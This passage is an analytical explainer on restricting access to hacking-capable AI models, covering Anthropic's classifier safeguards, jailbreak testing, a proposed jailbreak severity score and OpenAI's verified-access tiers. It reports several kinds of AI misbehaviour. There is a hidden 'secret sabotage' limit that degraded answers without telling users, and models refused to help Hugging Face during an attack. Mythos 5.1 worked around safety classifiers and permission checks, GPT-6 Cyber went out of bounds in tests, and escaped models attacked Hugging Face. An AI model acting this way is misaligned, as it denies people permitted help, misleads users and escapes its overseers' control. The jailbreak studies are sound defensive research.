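Nolan mentions no formal refusals, but waiting shortens the head start that access is meant to give. The Bank of England had pressed Anthropic on behalf of British banks. A central bank in a smaller country might not have got the same answer.

The White House imposed the export controls after the report of a jailbreak in Fable 5. According to the Stimson Center, the controls covered both Fable and Mythos and were so complicated to comply with that Anthropic withdrew both models entirely. A foreign bank could therefore meet all of Anthropic's conditions and still lose access because of a US government decision. The Stimson Center expects some countries to turn to Chinese models. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* reports that Sakana AI in Japan designed Fugu to work around access restrictions.

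In *Cut Off*, Leicht thinks foreign access will also get worse for economic reasons. A software company can sell one more licence at almost no cost, but each additional user of a leading AI model takes up scarce computing power, and the best models keep getting more expensive to run. Mythos-level ability may be cheap next year, but attackers and competitors may have something better by then.

Leicht suggests that American allies offer AI companies cheap energy for data centres in return for guaranteed access to the best models. If a company broke its promise, the host country could cut off the power. This threat would work against a company that wanted to save computing power for richer customers, but less well against an order like the one in June, because the host would be punishing the company for obeying American law. Leicht argues that companies with expensive foreign data centres would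 lobby Washington against such orders.

Making a hosted model public doesn't remove this dependence, since Fable 5 was public when the export controls stopped it. Open weights would remove the dependence for anyone who had already downloaded them and had the hardware to run the model.

### Scrutiny without public release

Defenders of restricted release can reply that models can be tested well without public access. The UK's AISI measured Mythos Preview's hacking skill without a public release. Brundage and colleagues credit AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, with finding safety problems in other models that developers then fixed before release. Contracted testers may also get better access than the public would. According to a comment on *Model access for third-parties*, METR has said publicly that OpenAI let it test GPT-5.6 Sol without the usual safeguards.

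Having many users does not guarantee careful testing. Brundage and colleagues note that attempts to break a model's safeguards depend on the tester's skill, and that benchmark results can mislead if the model saw the questions in training. Even if a thousand people post jailbreaks, they might never measure how often the model fails.

This is a good answer for dangers that governments already know to test for, such as attacks on company networks. It is less convincing for the infusion pump, because a few institutes can't employ experts on every kind of equipment. Brundage and colleagues also doubt that most governments can hire enough specialists or keep up with new models. They prefer private auditors under public supervision. But they warn that financial auditors failed at Enron and Wirecard, and that depending on a few large clients can lead to such failures. AI testers also depend on a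 few developers for access and sometimes for money.

Schneier proposes funded access for academic and civil-society researchers, along with independent audits and mandatory publication of overall performance figures. He says this does not require making models like Mythos widely available. These researchers could repeat Anthropic's tests, measure the false-alarm rate and try the model on medical devices. The extra risk might be modest, since a commenter on *Model access for third-parties* thought developers could limit it if, for example, there were a fifth as many outsiders as employees who already had access.

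Researcher access would not help a security company that competes with Glasswing's partners, or a foreign bank that loses access to the model because of an export order. It would also leave out experts nobody thought to invite, and it couldn't show how millions of ordinary users would behave. A developer that picked the researchers would be choosing its critics as well as its customers, so their scrutiny would be more credible if a university consortium or a public body chose them.

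## Can everyone have the model if its most dangerous skills are blocked?

A developer could offer a model to everyone and block only its dangerous skills, so that novelists and most programmers would lose little. Anthropic tried this on 9 June 2026, when it released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to selected partners.

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, so only the safeguards keep the public from using a very capable hacking tool. When Anthropic repeated its Firefox test without safeguards, Mythos 5 wrote a working exploit in 88.4% of trials. Opus 4.8, the best Claude model available to the public before June, did so in 8.8%.

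### What happens to a request

Suppose a programmer at the company that makes the clinics' appointment software suspects that patients can open each other's letters. She asks Fable 5 to write a script that proves it. Anthropic has trained the model to decline some dangerous requests and also runs two classifiers alongside it.

The first is a probe, a small detector that screens all traffic using the model's internal activations (the numbers the model computes as it processes text). If the probe flags a conversation, a separate language model examines it too, and the system uses both results to decide whether to block Fable 5's answer.

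If the system blocks the answer, it notifies the programmer and passes her request to Opus 4.8. That model has its own safeguards, so she may still not get her script. Anthropic also keeps all traffic for 30 days, which lets it look for attacks spread over many requests. It promises not to train new models on these records and to log every time an employee looks at them.

The classifiers' decision should depend on which of four categories the request belongs to. Anthropic published the categories in July:

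| Category | Examples | What Fable 5's classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing ransomware, sabotaging a power station | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Writing exploits, attacking a network to test it, finding flaws that other public models can't easily find | Block until Anthropic can limit access to known, legitimate users |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools can already find, scanning public systems | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
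| Benign use | Fixing a known flaw, debugging, analysing malware | Allow, apart from mistakes |

The programmer's script is an exploit, so it falls in the second category even though she is testing her own company's software. Anthropic acknowledges that security professionals do this work every day, but a classifier can't determine from the text who is asking or whether they have permission. If she asked Fable 5 to add the missing check instead, it should help her fully.

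The rule for finding flaws depends partly on other companies' models. Fable 5 may look for flaws that widely available models can find, but it should not reveal the very complex ones that normally take a top expert to find. The release therefore gives attackers little that is new. However, the public version helps defenders least with the flaws they would be most likely to miss without it, and Anthropic has to adjust the limit as competitors' models improve.

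### The safety margin

No classifier separates harmful requests from harmless ones perfectly, so Anthropic has to choose whether to err towards blocking harmless requests or allowing harmful ones. It chooses to block requests that are probably harmless unless they look clearly safe. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls these extra blocks a safety margin and says the company made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

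Suppose, for illustration, that 10 of every 10,000 requests are harmful. With a narrow margin, the classifiers block 9 of the 10, along with 100 harmless requests. With a wide margin, they block all 10, along with 500 harmless requests. Blocking the last harmful request therefore means blocking 400 more harmless ones. That would be worthwhile if the harmful request was for help with a pandemic virus, but not if it would have led to a defaced website.

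The margin also means that a user who gets slightly past the boundary will usually reach only requests that Anthropic blocked as a precaution, rather than the dangerous ones.

### How hard are the safeguards to break?

Anthropic first measured whether the classifiers detect undisguised hacking. ExploitBench, a test by outside researchers, gives a model 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine and measures how far it gets towards a working exploit. The classifiers flagged 407 of 410 runs (99.3%). But the flag came after an average of 27 turns, so the model may already have done some useful work.

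Real attackers will try to hide what they are doing. Anthropic divides successful jailbreaks into three classes by what they unlock:

- A minor jailbreak gets an answer from inside the safety margin. The clinic programmer might get a list of flaws that any public scanner would also have found.
- A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific dangerous behaviour, such as writing exploits for a single kind of flaw.
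- A universal jailbreak unlocks a wide range of dangerous behaviour, so an attacker can use the same method from the first step of an attack to the last.

The difference matters because real attacks have many steps. Taking over AISI's simulated company network required 32, and an attacker who can unlock the model's help with only one of them must do the other 31 with other tools.

Before and around the launch, several groups tried to break the safeguards. Anthropic's system card reports these results:

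| Who tried | What they attacked | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a public competition | Opus 4.8 with safeguards similar to Fable 5's | About 100,000 attempts, or roughly 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreak; two that worked on one task each |
| Participants in a private competition | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No successful jailbreak |
| Trajectory Labs, a testing company | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days to adapt an earlier method, and about five more looking for a universal one | Exploited one Firefox flaw and completed some simpler tasks; no universal jailbreak |
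| UK AISI | Fable 5's final safeguards | A few hours, then about two days | Answers to single hacking questions, then sometimes several steps of an attack |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per task | Completed 5% of short tasks, against 57% for Opus 4.8 |

The launch announcement emphasised that over 1,000 hours of testing had produced no universal jailbreak. Nearly all of that testing was on Opus 4.8. The participants couldn't automate their attacks or go back to an earlier point in a conversation after a block, but a criminal might be able to do both.

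AISI's result is the most worrying because it concerns the safeguards Anthropic actually launched. Within hours, AISI had a method that got past them for questions about finding and exploiting flaws. By launch day it had not reliably got Fable 5 to complete a long attack, but it was still working on that. AISI warned against using its testing times to compare Fable 5 with other models. Even so, the public competition's long run of failures looks less reassuring after a skilled team got that far in about two days.

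Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI claims that its safeguards will stop all misuse. There are endless ways to phrase a request, and a classifier that blocked every phrasing that might be harmful would also block a lot of ordinary programming. Anthropic thinks that preventing all universal jailbreaks is probably impossible. It wants any that remain to be so slow and expensive that it can detect and stop them before anyone uses them on a large scale. It expected the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts.

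Several days is a small obstacle for a state's hackers, who can spend months on a target. It is a much larger one for less skilled attackers, unless someone publishes a method they can copy.

### What the Amazon researchers found

The Amazon researchers' jailbreak led to the export controls of 12 June. Nearly everything known about the jailbreak comes from the account Anthropic published on 30 June, when the government lifted the controls.

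| Finding | Whose finding it is |
|---|---|
| The bypass got Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one | Amazon's, as Anthropic describes it |
| Weaker models, including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities | Anthropic's alone |
| All eight weaker models tested could write the same demonstration | Anthropic's alone |
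| A new classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases | Anthropic's alone |
| Fable 5's old and new safeguards are both "extraordinarily strong" | CAISI's, as Anthropic reports it |

Anthropic concluded that the bypass was minor because it had unlocked only routine defensive work within the safety margin. An outside summary, *Fable’s Return and Fallout*, makes the bypass sound more serious, saying the researchers obtained information about how to conduct a cyberattack. Both descriptions could fit the same output, because code that demonstrates a flaw to the software's owner also shows an attacker how to exploit it.

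The comparison with weaker models is the best evidence for Anthropic's view. One of the eight was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and much older model, so the demonstration can't have needed Mythos-level skill. But the comparison covers only what the Amazon researchers got. It doesn't show what someone with the same method and more time could have got from Fable 5, which matters more for judging the risk. Anthropic also doesn't say whether it pointed the weaker models to the flawed passages, as Aisle did in its similar test of small models, which limited what that test could show.

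Anthropic badly wanted the restrictions lifted when it ran these tests, which is a reason for someone else to repeat them. CAISI's reported view helps because CAISI is part of the Department of Commerce, which had imposed the restrictions and then lifted them. But that view is about the safeguards' general strength and doesn't establish whether this particular bypass was harmless.

A block rate of 99% sounds almost complete, but an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be

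*1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63*

Assuming that each attempt is independent overstates the attacker's chances, since a classifier that blocks a request once will probably block a similar one. He would also have triggered the classifier dozens of times from a single account, which the later monitoring could notice. According to Anthropic, what gets through may not be detailed enough to help him.

### The cost to honest users

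The same classifier made Fable 5 worse for other people. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, and within days of the model's return, users complained that their coding work had become more restricted.

At launch, Anthropic's classifiers had triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but the rate varied widely by type of work. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations couldn't fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their test questions or handed them to Opus 4.8. On ProgramBench, a programming test, the handover rate was 100%. For some kinds of work, customers who chose Fable 5 may have been using Opus 4.8 most of the time.

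They could at least see when this happened, but for requests about building leading AI models, Anthropic originally made Fable 5 less effective without telling the user. It was worried that the model would help less careful developers catch up. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that researchers and programmers accused the company of "secret sabotage". By 11 June, Anthropic had replaced the hidden limit with a visible handover. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's apology for having "made the wrong tradeoff" and adds that Anthropic should have dropped this category of refusals altogether.

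The hidden limit would have been a problem even for someone who agreed with its purpose. A user who gets a bad answer without warning can't tell whether the model is weak or the safeguards interfered, so nobody outside the company can measure how often the safeguards worsen answers to harmless requests.

Biologists had the hardest time because Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, thezvi called the range of diverted questions "sometimes comically" broad. Anthropic blocked so much because it was worried about well-resourced groups that could disguise weapons work as ordinary research, and because the models had become much better at real laboratory science.

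Harmless and harmful biology are also hard to tell apart. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. Its developers started by isolating the parts of a snake's venom that make a victim's blood pressure collapse. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen the vaccine protects against. A classifier that blocked all work with toxins and pathogens would block these projects too.

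In August, Anthropic retrained the biology classifier with more detailed rules, and in the company's tests Fable 5 passed about 85% fewer biology requests to a weaker model. Fable 5 should now answer most questions about symptoms, laboratory results and schoolwork. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model (now Opus 5), so Fable 5 remains unsuitable for professional drug development.

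An 85% reduction is a large improvement for users, but outsiders can't tell from that figure whether the new classifier is more accurate or is just more lenient and so misses more harmful requests. Anthropic reported that the new version still "generally" triggers on harmful and dual-use research, but did not publish how many harmful requests it misses compared with the old one.

Anthropic says the alternative to its broad block at launch was to hold back the whole model for weeks or months while it improved the classifier. This is a fair defence. Programmers got Fable 5 in June because Anthropic was willing to give biologists a bad version, and biologists still had the older model.

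Businesses also lose some confidentiality under the safeguards, because they can't opt out of the 30-day record of their traffic. The consultancy Forrester, in *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, warned customers that safety monitoring and possible government access to their data had become "adjacent concepts".

### Scoring a jailbreak

The dispute over Amazon's discovery was hard to settle partly because nobody had an agreed way of measuring how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic is therefore drafting a severity score with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It has four parts:

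- **Capability gain** measures how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools he already has, including other AI models.
- **Breadth** measures how many kinds of target or task it works on.
- **Ease of weaponization** measures how little effort and skill it takes to get from the method to a working attack.
- **Discoverability** measures how easily an attacker could get hold of the method.

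In a hypothetical case, a researcher finds a jailbreak that gets a public model to turn browser crashes into working exploits. The jailbreak takes a skilled user many attempts, and she reports it only to the developer. A month later, someone else finds the same method and posts a program online that automates it. A year later, an open-weight model can write the same exploits without a jailbreak.

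| Part of the score | After the private report | After the program appears online | After the open-weight model appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | High | High | Zero |
| Breadth | Moderate, since it works on many flaws but for one kind of task | Moderate | Not scored |
| Ease of weaponization | Low | High | Not scored |
| Discoverability | Zero | Full score | Not scored |

Graders add the four scores to get a provisional level: None, Low, Medium, High or Critical. Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below it. The rating of the jailbreak in the example would change even though the public model's behaviour stayed the same. It would move up the scale when the program appeared online, then drop to None when the open-weight model appeared, because scoring stops when the capability gain is zero.

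Graders may raise the provisional level but not lower it. They might raise it if the developer had no quick way to block the jailbreak, or if the jailbreak had revealed a new critical flaw in widely used software, even if the method was narrow and unreliable.

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares Anthropic's proposed score with CVSS, the scoring system that security teams use for software vulnerabilities. A CVSS base score describes the flaw itself, so it stays the same when attackers' other tools improve. Anthropic's score is closer to marginal risk, which makes it more useful for deciding how quickly to respond, but graders will have to keep rechecking old scores.

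If Anthropic's tests were right, Amazon's bypass would have a capability gain of zero and a severity of None. It is awkward that the company under suspicion drafted the scale after the event and that its own case gets the lowest possible score. The principle is still sensible, because a jailbreak adds little danger if it reveals only what anyone can get from other public models. But the rating depends heavily on the first of the four numbers, capability gain. A developer that tests a few easy examples could honestly report a gain of zero and miss what the same jailbreak can do with harder ones, so an outside body would judge that number better than the developer.

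### GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1

OpenAI made a similar split with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Astra was the first model OpenAI rated Critical for cybersecurity, and the public version refuses advanced security requests. A small group of testers, including the US government and organisations that protect important infrastructure, got access to Astra's full hacking abilities, according to *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026).

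In one of OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also monitors what the model does and can stop it partway, so some of the requests it accepted might not have got an attacker very far. The refusal rate does not measure how many legitimate requests Astra turns down, and OpenAI has admitted that its limits on the model will prevent some legitimate defensive work.

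Fried (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, reports that a false alarm from Astra's safeguards may slow, pause or stop a task, even one unrelated to security. ChatGPT users may have to review the flagged action, while for customers who use the programming interface, the task stops. Fable 5's handover to a weaker model seems better for a company that leaves a model working overnight, because the work continues. One reason for OpenAI's approach is that its monitoring also looks for actions the user never authorised. Handing a task to another model makes less sense when the task itself may have gone wrong.

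False refusals can do the most damage in an emergency. When OpenAI's escaped models attacked Hugging Face in July, it tried to use Anthropic's models to fight the attack. They refused to help, according to Forlini, so Hugging Face turned to an open Chinese model. The safeguards hindered the victim without stopping the attack, which came from models OpenAI was testing without its usual protections.

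Anthropic loosened one restriction in Fable 5.1, released on 1 September. Any user can now use it to search source code for vulnerabilities, which is roughly what Amazon's bypass got Fable 5 to do in June, but it still blocks exploit writing. Anthropic reported that Fable 5.1 raised fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch, but more than the less capable Opus 5, because the company had kept a wide safety margin around the stronger model.

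Anthropic found no evidence of a Critical jailbreak for Fable 5.1, but that does not rule out one rated High, the lower rating on its scale. Its staff also noticed that Mythos 5.1, the restricted version, rarely worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks to finish a task during internal use. These and some related cases made up less than 0.01% of the outputs Anthropic monitored, but they suggest that a developer may have to protect its safeguards from the model as well as from the user.

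Anthropic also used Mythos 5.1 to power Claude Security, which scans a company's code and suggests patches for people to review. It is available to every Enterprise customer. These customers benefit from the restricted model's skill but cannot ask it for whatever they like. This suits the clinic programmer's employer better than a public model that refuses to help with her script. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* has since succeeded Fable 5.1 at a price about 20% lower.

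### Why the method fails for open weights

All these arrangements depend on the developer controlling the computers that run the model. The classifiers and the system that hands requests to Opus 4.8 are separate from the model itself. A person who had Fable 5's weights could run the model without them, and would in effect have Mythos 5. Any refusals Anthropic had trained into the weights would remain, but a determined user could train those away, as with gpt-oss.

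Because Anthropic hosts Fable 5, it could also respond to Amazon's bypass with a new classifier in less than three weeks, and every user got the classifier at once. If Anthropic had published the weights, it could have offered a safer version, but attackers would have kept the old one.

The remaining option is to remove the dangerous skill from the weights before publishing them. This is difficult when the skill comes from general ability, as Mythos Preview's hacking skill did. Anthropic found something similar in biology when it tested whether its models could predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a harmless virus's outer shell. Such predictions are useful for designing gene therapies but could also help someone design dangerous viruses. The Mythos-class models outperformed specialised protein models without having been trained for the task. A developer that tried to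 remove such an ability might also have to remove a lot of ordinary biology or programming.

Some of a hosted model's abilities can still end up in open models. A competitor can train another model on large numbers of the hosted model's answers, a method called distillation, and then publish the result without safeguards. When Fable 5's classifiers detect such an attempt, it hands the requests to Opus 4.8, so the competitor can train only on Opus 4.8's answers. This protection depends on the classifiers recognising the attempt among millions of ordinary requests.

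## Can verified individuals and small teams have access too?

Fable 5 blocks the clinic programmer's script because its classifiers can't identify the user. If the developer knew who she was and she had promised to test only her own company's software, it could allow the request. Verified access applies this idea by giving applicants who pass the developer's checks a model that refuses less.

### Differential access

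Policy researchers call the wider strategy differential access: shaping who gets advanced hacking abilities so that defenders gain more from them than attackers do. Besides keeping attackers out, a developer may have to pay for a hospital's use of a model or train its staff, because many defenders lack the money or skill to adopt one on their own.

The strategy has three approaches, which get stricter as models get more dangerous:

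- **Promote access:** the developer offers the model widely, perhaps with open weights, and encourages defenders to use it.
- **Manage access:** the developer checks users and controls which abilities each of them gets.
- **Deny by default:** the developer admits a few chosen defenders, or in the extreme case only its own staff and governments.

Who gets access depends on what the model can do, what the developer wants to achieve (fewer flaws in open-source libraries, for example), and which defenders could help. Developers can judge defenders by how much other people depend on them and by how safely and competently they would use the model. A large software company does well on both. A hospital matters a lot to its patients but may have nobody who can supervise an AI that attacks networks. A small shop does badly on both, so a developer managing access to a risky model would usually not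 give it access.

Testing for competence is reasonable, since a careless user could lose a password or use the model on live equipment. But it favours organisations that already defend themselves well. If a hospital failed the test, for example, the developer could attack the hospital's network with its permission and hand over only the results.

### Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI runs the best-documented programme of verified access, which started in February 2026 with GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI's automatic checks could cut off an account that looked suspicious, and a programmer who lost access to the model this way could regain it by joining the programme. In *Cyber Safety*, a guide for developers, OpenAI said it hoped very few users would need to join. Teams that wanted a more permissive model could only express interest in an invite-only scheme, according to OpenAI's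 *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026).

Two months later, OpenAI wanted thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams to join. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described this as a shift from restricting what models can do to checking who uses them. Since then OpenAI has released four models for security work:

| Date in 2026 | Model | Who could get it at first | How it differed from the ordinary model |
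|---|---|---|---|
| 14 April | GPT-5.4-Cyber | Vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers | Refused less and could analyse finished programs without their source code |
| 7 May | GPT-5.5-Cyber | Defenders of critical infrastructure | Refused less, with about the same skill |
| 10 August | GPT-5.6-Cyber | Approved members of a new tier, Daybreak Red | Refused far less and had extra training in finding and exploiting flaws |
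| 5 November | GPT-6 Cyber | Selected Daybreak Red customers | Outperformed GPT-6 Astra on most security tasks |

Most verified users got the ordinary model with looser safeguards rather than any of these models. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares the public and verified versions of GPT-5.5 using a published flaw in React, a toolkit for building websites. When a user asked for an exploit, the public version refused and offered a program that checks for outdated versions of React. The version for verified users built a vulnerable practice server and an exploit that worked on it.

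The user then asked for an attack on a live web address. The verified version of GPT-5.5 refused, but GPT-5.5-Cyber wrote a program to attack the address. It tried the program on a vulnerable test server, broke in and read details of the operating system. So the clinic programmer would have needed only the middle level of access to get a script that fetches a test letter from a copy of the software.

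### Blue, Red and GPT-6 Cyber

In August, OpenAI divided the programme into two tiers of Daybreak, its collection of security services. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work such as reviewing code, analysing malware and responding to break-ins. It removes the separate filters that screen security requests, but the model itself can still refuse. Daybreak Red is for people who build exploits or attack systems with the owner's permission.

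OpenAI tested the three versions on advanced requests, such as chaining exploits together or getting past a login. The public GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them, the Blue version 2.0%, and GPT-5.6-Cyber 95.0%. The test contains only the kind of work OpenAI reserves for Red, so Blue's low score doesn't show how often it helps with a code review.

The models in the two tiers differ more in which requests they refuse than in skill. In a test of turning flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into full exploits, GPT-5.6 Sol with Blue access did better than GPT-5.6-Cyber at the standard length. It also scored higher at finding flaws and writing them up, apparently because GPT-5.6-Cyber's reports were sometimes too short. Blue members can therefore use a very capable hacking model, although it refuses some requests.

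By mid-November the levels of access looked like this, according to OpenAI's help page for members:

| Level | What the applicant needs | What it unlocks |
|---|---|---|
| Blue, as an individual | A paid plan, an identity check, a minimum age of 18 and a physical security key | Fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna |
| Blue, as an organisation | A review of the organisation | The same, for staff the organisation selects |
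| Red | A separate approval | GPT-5.6-Cyber, and fewer refusals from GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Terra |
| GPT-6 Cyber | Red access, a further approval for this model, and requests from approved network addresses | GPT-6 Cyber |

OpenAI also monitors GPT-6 Cyber more closely. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* reports that OpenAI checks whether the model's actions match the user's permissions and still blocks some requests that could severely harm essential services. The Vanguard USA reports that the model contacts OpenAI more often when a request is risky.

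Part of this monitoring guards against the model attacking something its user never meant it to touch. OpenAI tested for this by leaving a tempting but forbidden service within reach. Without special safety instructions, GPT-6 Cyber went out of bounds in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. This is a large improvement if it carries over to real networks, but it doesn't protect against a customer who lies about what is out of bounds.

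OpenAI opened GPT-5.6-Cyber to every Red customer on the day it announced GPT-6 Cyber, according to UA.News' *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Cyber with Critical rating*. It planned to do the same with GPT-6 Cyber "over the coming weeks" (Shao, 2026, *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*). Eleven days later, Red customers still needed the extra approval for GPT-6 Cyber.

Individuals have gained less. In August, Blue removed the filters from GPT-5.6 Sol, then one of OpenAI's leading models, but in November Astra kept its standard safeguards for Blue members. OpenAI says it is working to change this, and Shao reports that the company is letting more organisations and individual researchers test Astra for defensive work. For now, most verified individuals have relaxed safeguards only on models other than Astra.

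### Three applicants

A volunteer who maintains a small compression library can qualify for Blue without an employer or a record of paid reports, which is an advantage over limiting access to a list of partners. She needs a paid plan and a physical security key, and has to pass the identity check. Getting permission to test the code is simple because it is hers. But if she is 17, OpenAI will reject her no matter how good her work is.

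Blue will probably cover most of what she needs, because she can use it to find flaws in her code and check her patches. It is less certain that she could get Red. OpenAI said in August that approved individuals could join either tier, but its later help page says Red approval makes an organisation eligible for GPT-5.6-Cyber, and a library with one maintainer may not have an organisation. She could also apply to Codex for Open Source, through which OpenAI gives selected maintainers a scanner and free credits, but her library would have to count as a critical project.

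The hospital's two technicians face a more awkward choice. If they apply as individuals, each needs a key and the stricter account settings that go with it, and those settings aren't available on accounts managed by an employer. If the hospital applies instead, OpenAI may ask about its security skills, the work it has planned and the workspace it will use. OpenAI's June guidance also lists the applicant's ability to strengthen the wider cybersecurity ecosystem as a factor. Two people who want to keep one hospital running have a weaker case on that factor than a security company that can say its discoveries protect thousands of customers, although the technicians may need the help more.

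The technicians had to find out whether visitors on the Wi-Fi could reach an old scanner that nobody can patch. With Blue, they could have a model review the network's settings, which might be enough. They would probably need Red to simulate an attack on the live network.

Money should be a smaller obstacle. In September, OpenAI promised $1 billion in subsidised access, training and technical support for essential services around the world in *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*. OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel cost about $1.2 million, so if the full billion went to running models, it would pay for more than 800 searches of that size, and a hospital network is far smaller than Linux. The technicians' time is harder to subsidise. The hospital could hire a security firm that has its own access, since members may test other people's systems with explicit permission. Under the June terms, the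 firm could not pass that access on to the hospital. But approved security companies can build OpenAI's abilities into their own products through a separate partner programme, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*.

The third applicant is a freelance researcher outside the United States who earns her living from bug bounties. OpenAI says it cannot approve accounts in regions where Daybreak is unavailable, though being foreign does not by itself rule her out. Microsoft's bounty programme paid people in 64 countries last year, so a regional limit could exclude researchers whose work already protects American software.

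If her region is covered, she still needs permission for each target. Bounty programmes usually grant it in their published rules for the systems they name. If she notices a flaw in the website of a clinic with no such programme, she can't test it under OpenAI's terms until the clinic agrees. The rule is sensible and similar to the law in many countries, but it means verified access helps her least with owners who have never thought about security.

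### Waiting, refusals and complaints

OpenAI gives applicants no fixed waiting time. The identity check may be quick, but the final decision depends on a wider review. An applicant who fails may get another attempt. If she is still ineligible, support staff can't overrule the decision or tell her what the checks found. A rejected maintainer could therefore find it hard to tell whether the reason was a blurred photograph or a suspicious history.

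Members can also lose access through no fault of their own. OpenAI removed an unspecified number of individual users' Blue accounts after a technical problem in its verification process. It apologised, but asked them to reapply under the current requirements and did not guarantee that they would regain access.

According to The Vanguard USA, some security researchers told TechCrunch that Blue's limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers using open-weight models with the safeguards removed. OpenAI has more reason to worry about this complaint than any other about Blue, and the 2.0% completion rate supports it for advanced attack work. Red is meant to solve the problem. One early customer, the security firm SpecterOps, said GPT-5.6-Cyber had finished in under a day work that earlier models had not managed in weeks of occasional effort. OpenAI published that quote in its announcement,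 so it is unlikely to be a typical customer's view.

Alex Goller of the security company Illumio said in Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* that Blue fixes the gap that left Hugging Face unable to use leading models during July's attack. It helps only people who joined beforehand. A hospital that discovers an intruder can't wait for a review of unknown length, so it would need to have applied before the attack.

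### Does OpenAI avoid deciding who gets to defend themselves?

Anthropic had hand-picked its partners for Glasswing. In April, OpenAI argued against this approach, saying that a developer should not "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) instead promised clear, objective criteria, such as strong identity checks, which the company would automate over time.

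OpenAI comes closest to keeping this promise in Blue's individual route. Anyone in a covered region can read most of the requirements and check in advance whether they have the right plan and key. OpenAI says "thousands" of security professionals now take part in Daybreak. Glasswing, by comparison, had about 200 members in June.

For higher levels of access, OpenAI uses its own judgement. One criterion is an applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which no applicant can measure, and OpenAI says that buying its services does not guarantee access to its specialised models. It chose the first GPT-6 Cyber customers itself, separately from any role the government plays in such choices. Early users included Mozilla and two Glasswing launch partners, Palo Alto Networks and Cisco. OpenAI had never promised everyone its strongest security model, since the April announcement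 already limited GPT-5.4-Cyber to a small vetted group.

This is a reasonable way to treat a model that can build hundreds of Linux exploits, but it is still central decision-making. OpenAI differed from Anthropic in having a large lower tier from the beginning. That difference has since shrunk, because Anthropic announced in October that it would bring Glasswing into a wider programme for security professionals. Google also gives vetted defenders its Gemini 4 Argon model without cybersecurity safeguards, through its Fairwind programme. All three companies now screen users before relaxing their safeguards, so they could be compared by how many people they turn away and why.

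### What identity checks cannot do

A criminal who can't pass the checks may try to steal the account of someone who has, so OpenAI requires individuals to have a physical key. The key holds a secret that can't be copied to another device, so a thief who tricks a member into typing a password on a fake website still can't log in. A passkey stored on a phone or in a password manager doesn't qualify. OpenAI first set a deadline of 1 September, but later gave existing members until 1 October.

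Someone who takes over a member's computer after she has logged in may not need the key. Software that uses a model through the programming interface identifies itself with a string of text, which is easy to copy. GPT-6 Cyber reduces this risk by accepting requests only from approved network addresses, so a stolen string won't work from the thief's own connection. It could still work for an intruder inside the customer's network.

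These protections can also delay or lock out honest users. A technician who loses her only key must wait at least 48 hours after entering a valid recovery key before she can get back into her account. If she has lost her recovery keys too, she may never get the account back.

Insiders are harder to stop because they have real credentials. OpenAI may check an organisation as a whole rather than each employee, and the organisation's administrators then decide which staff can use the model. A volunteer may therefore have to show identity documents to use Blue, while a bank's new contractor gets access to Red through his manager. The bank has good reasons to be careful, but OpenAI is relying on the bank's judgement about someone OpenAI may never have checked.

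Verification also requires applicants to give up some privacy. Willison (2026) noted that individuals had to submit a photo of their government ID, which a company called Persona processed. Some security researchers publish under pseudonyms, and one who investigates her own government's spying tools may not want any company to hold a record linking her passport to that work. Organisations worry more about their code. OpenAI warned in April that customers who asked it to keep no record of their requests might face limits on permissive models. Customers with that arrangement must now set up a system called Private Safety Processing before they can use GPT-6 Cyber.

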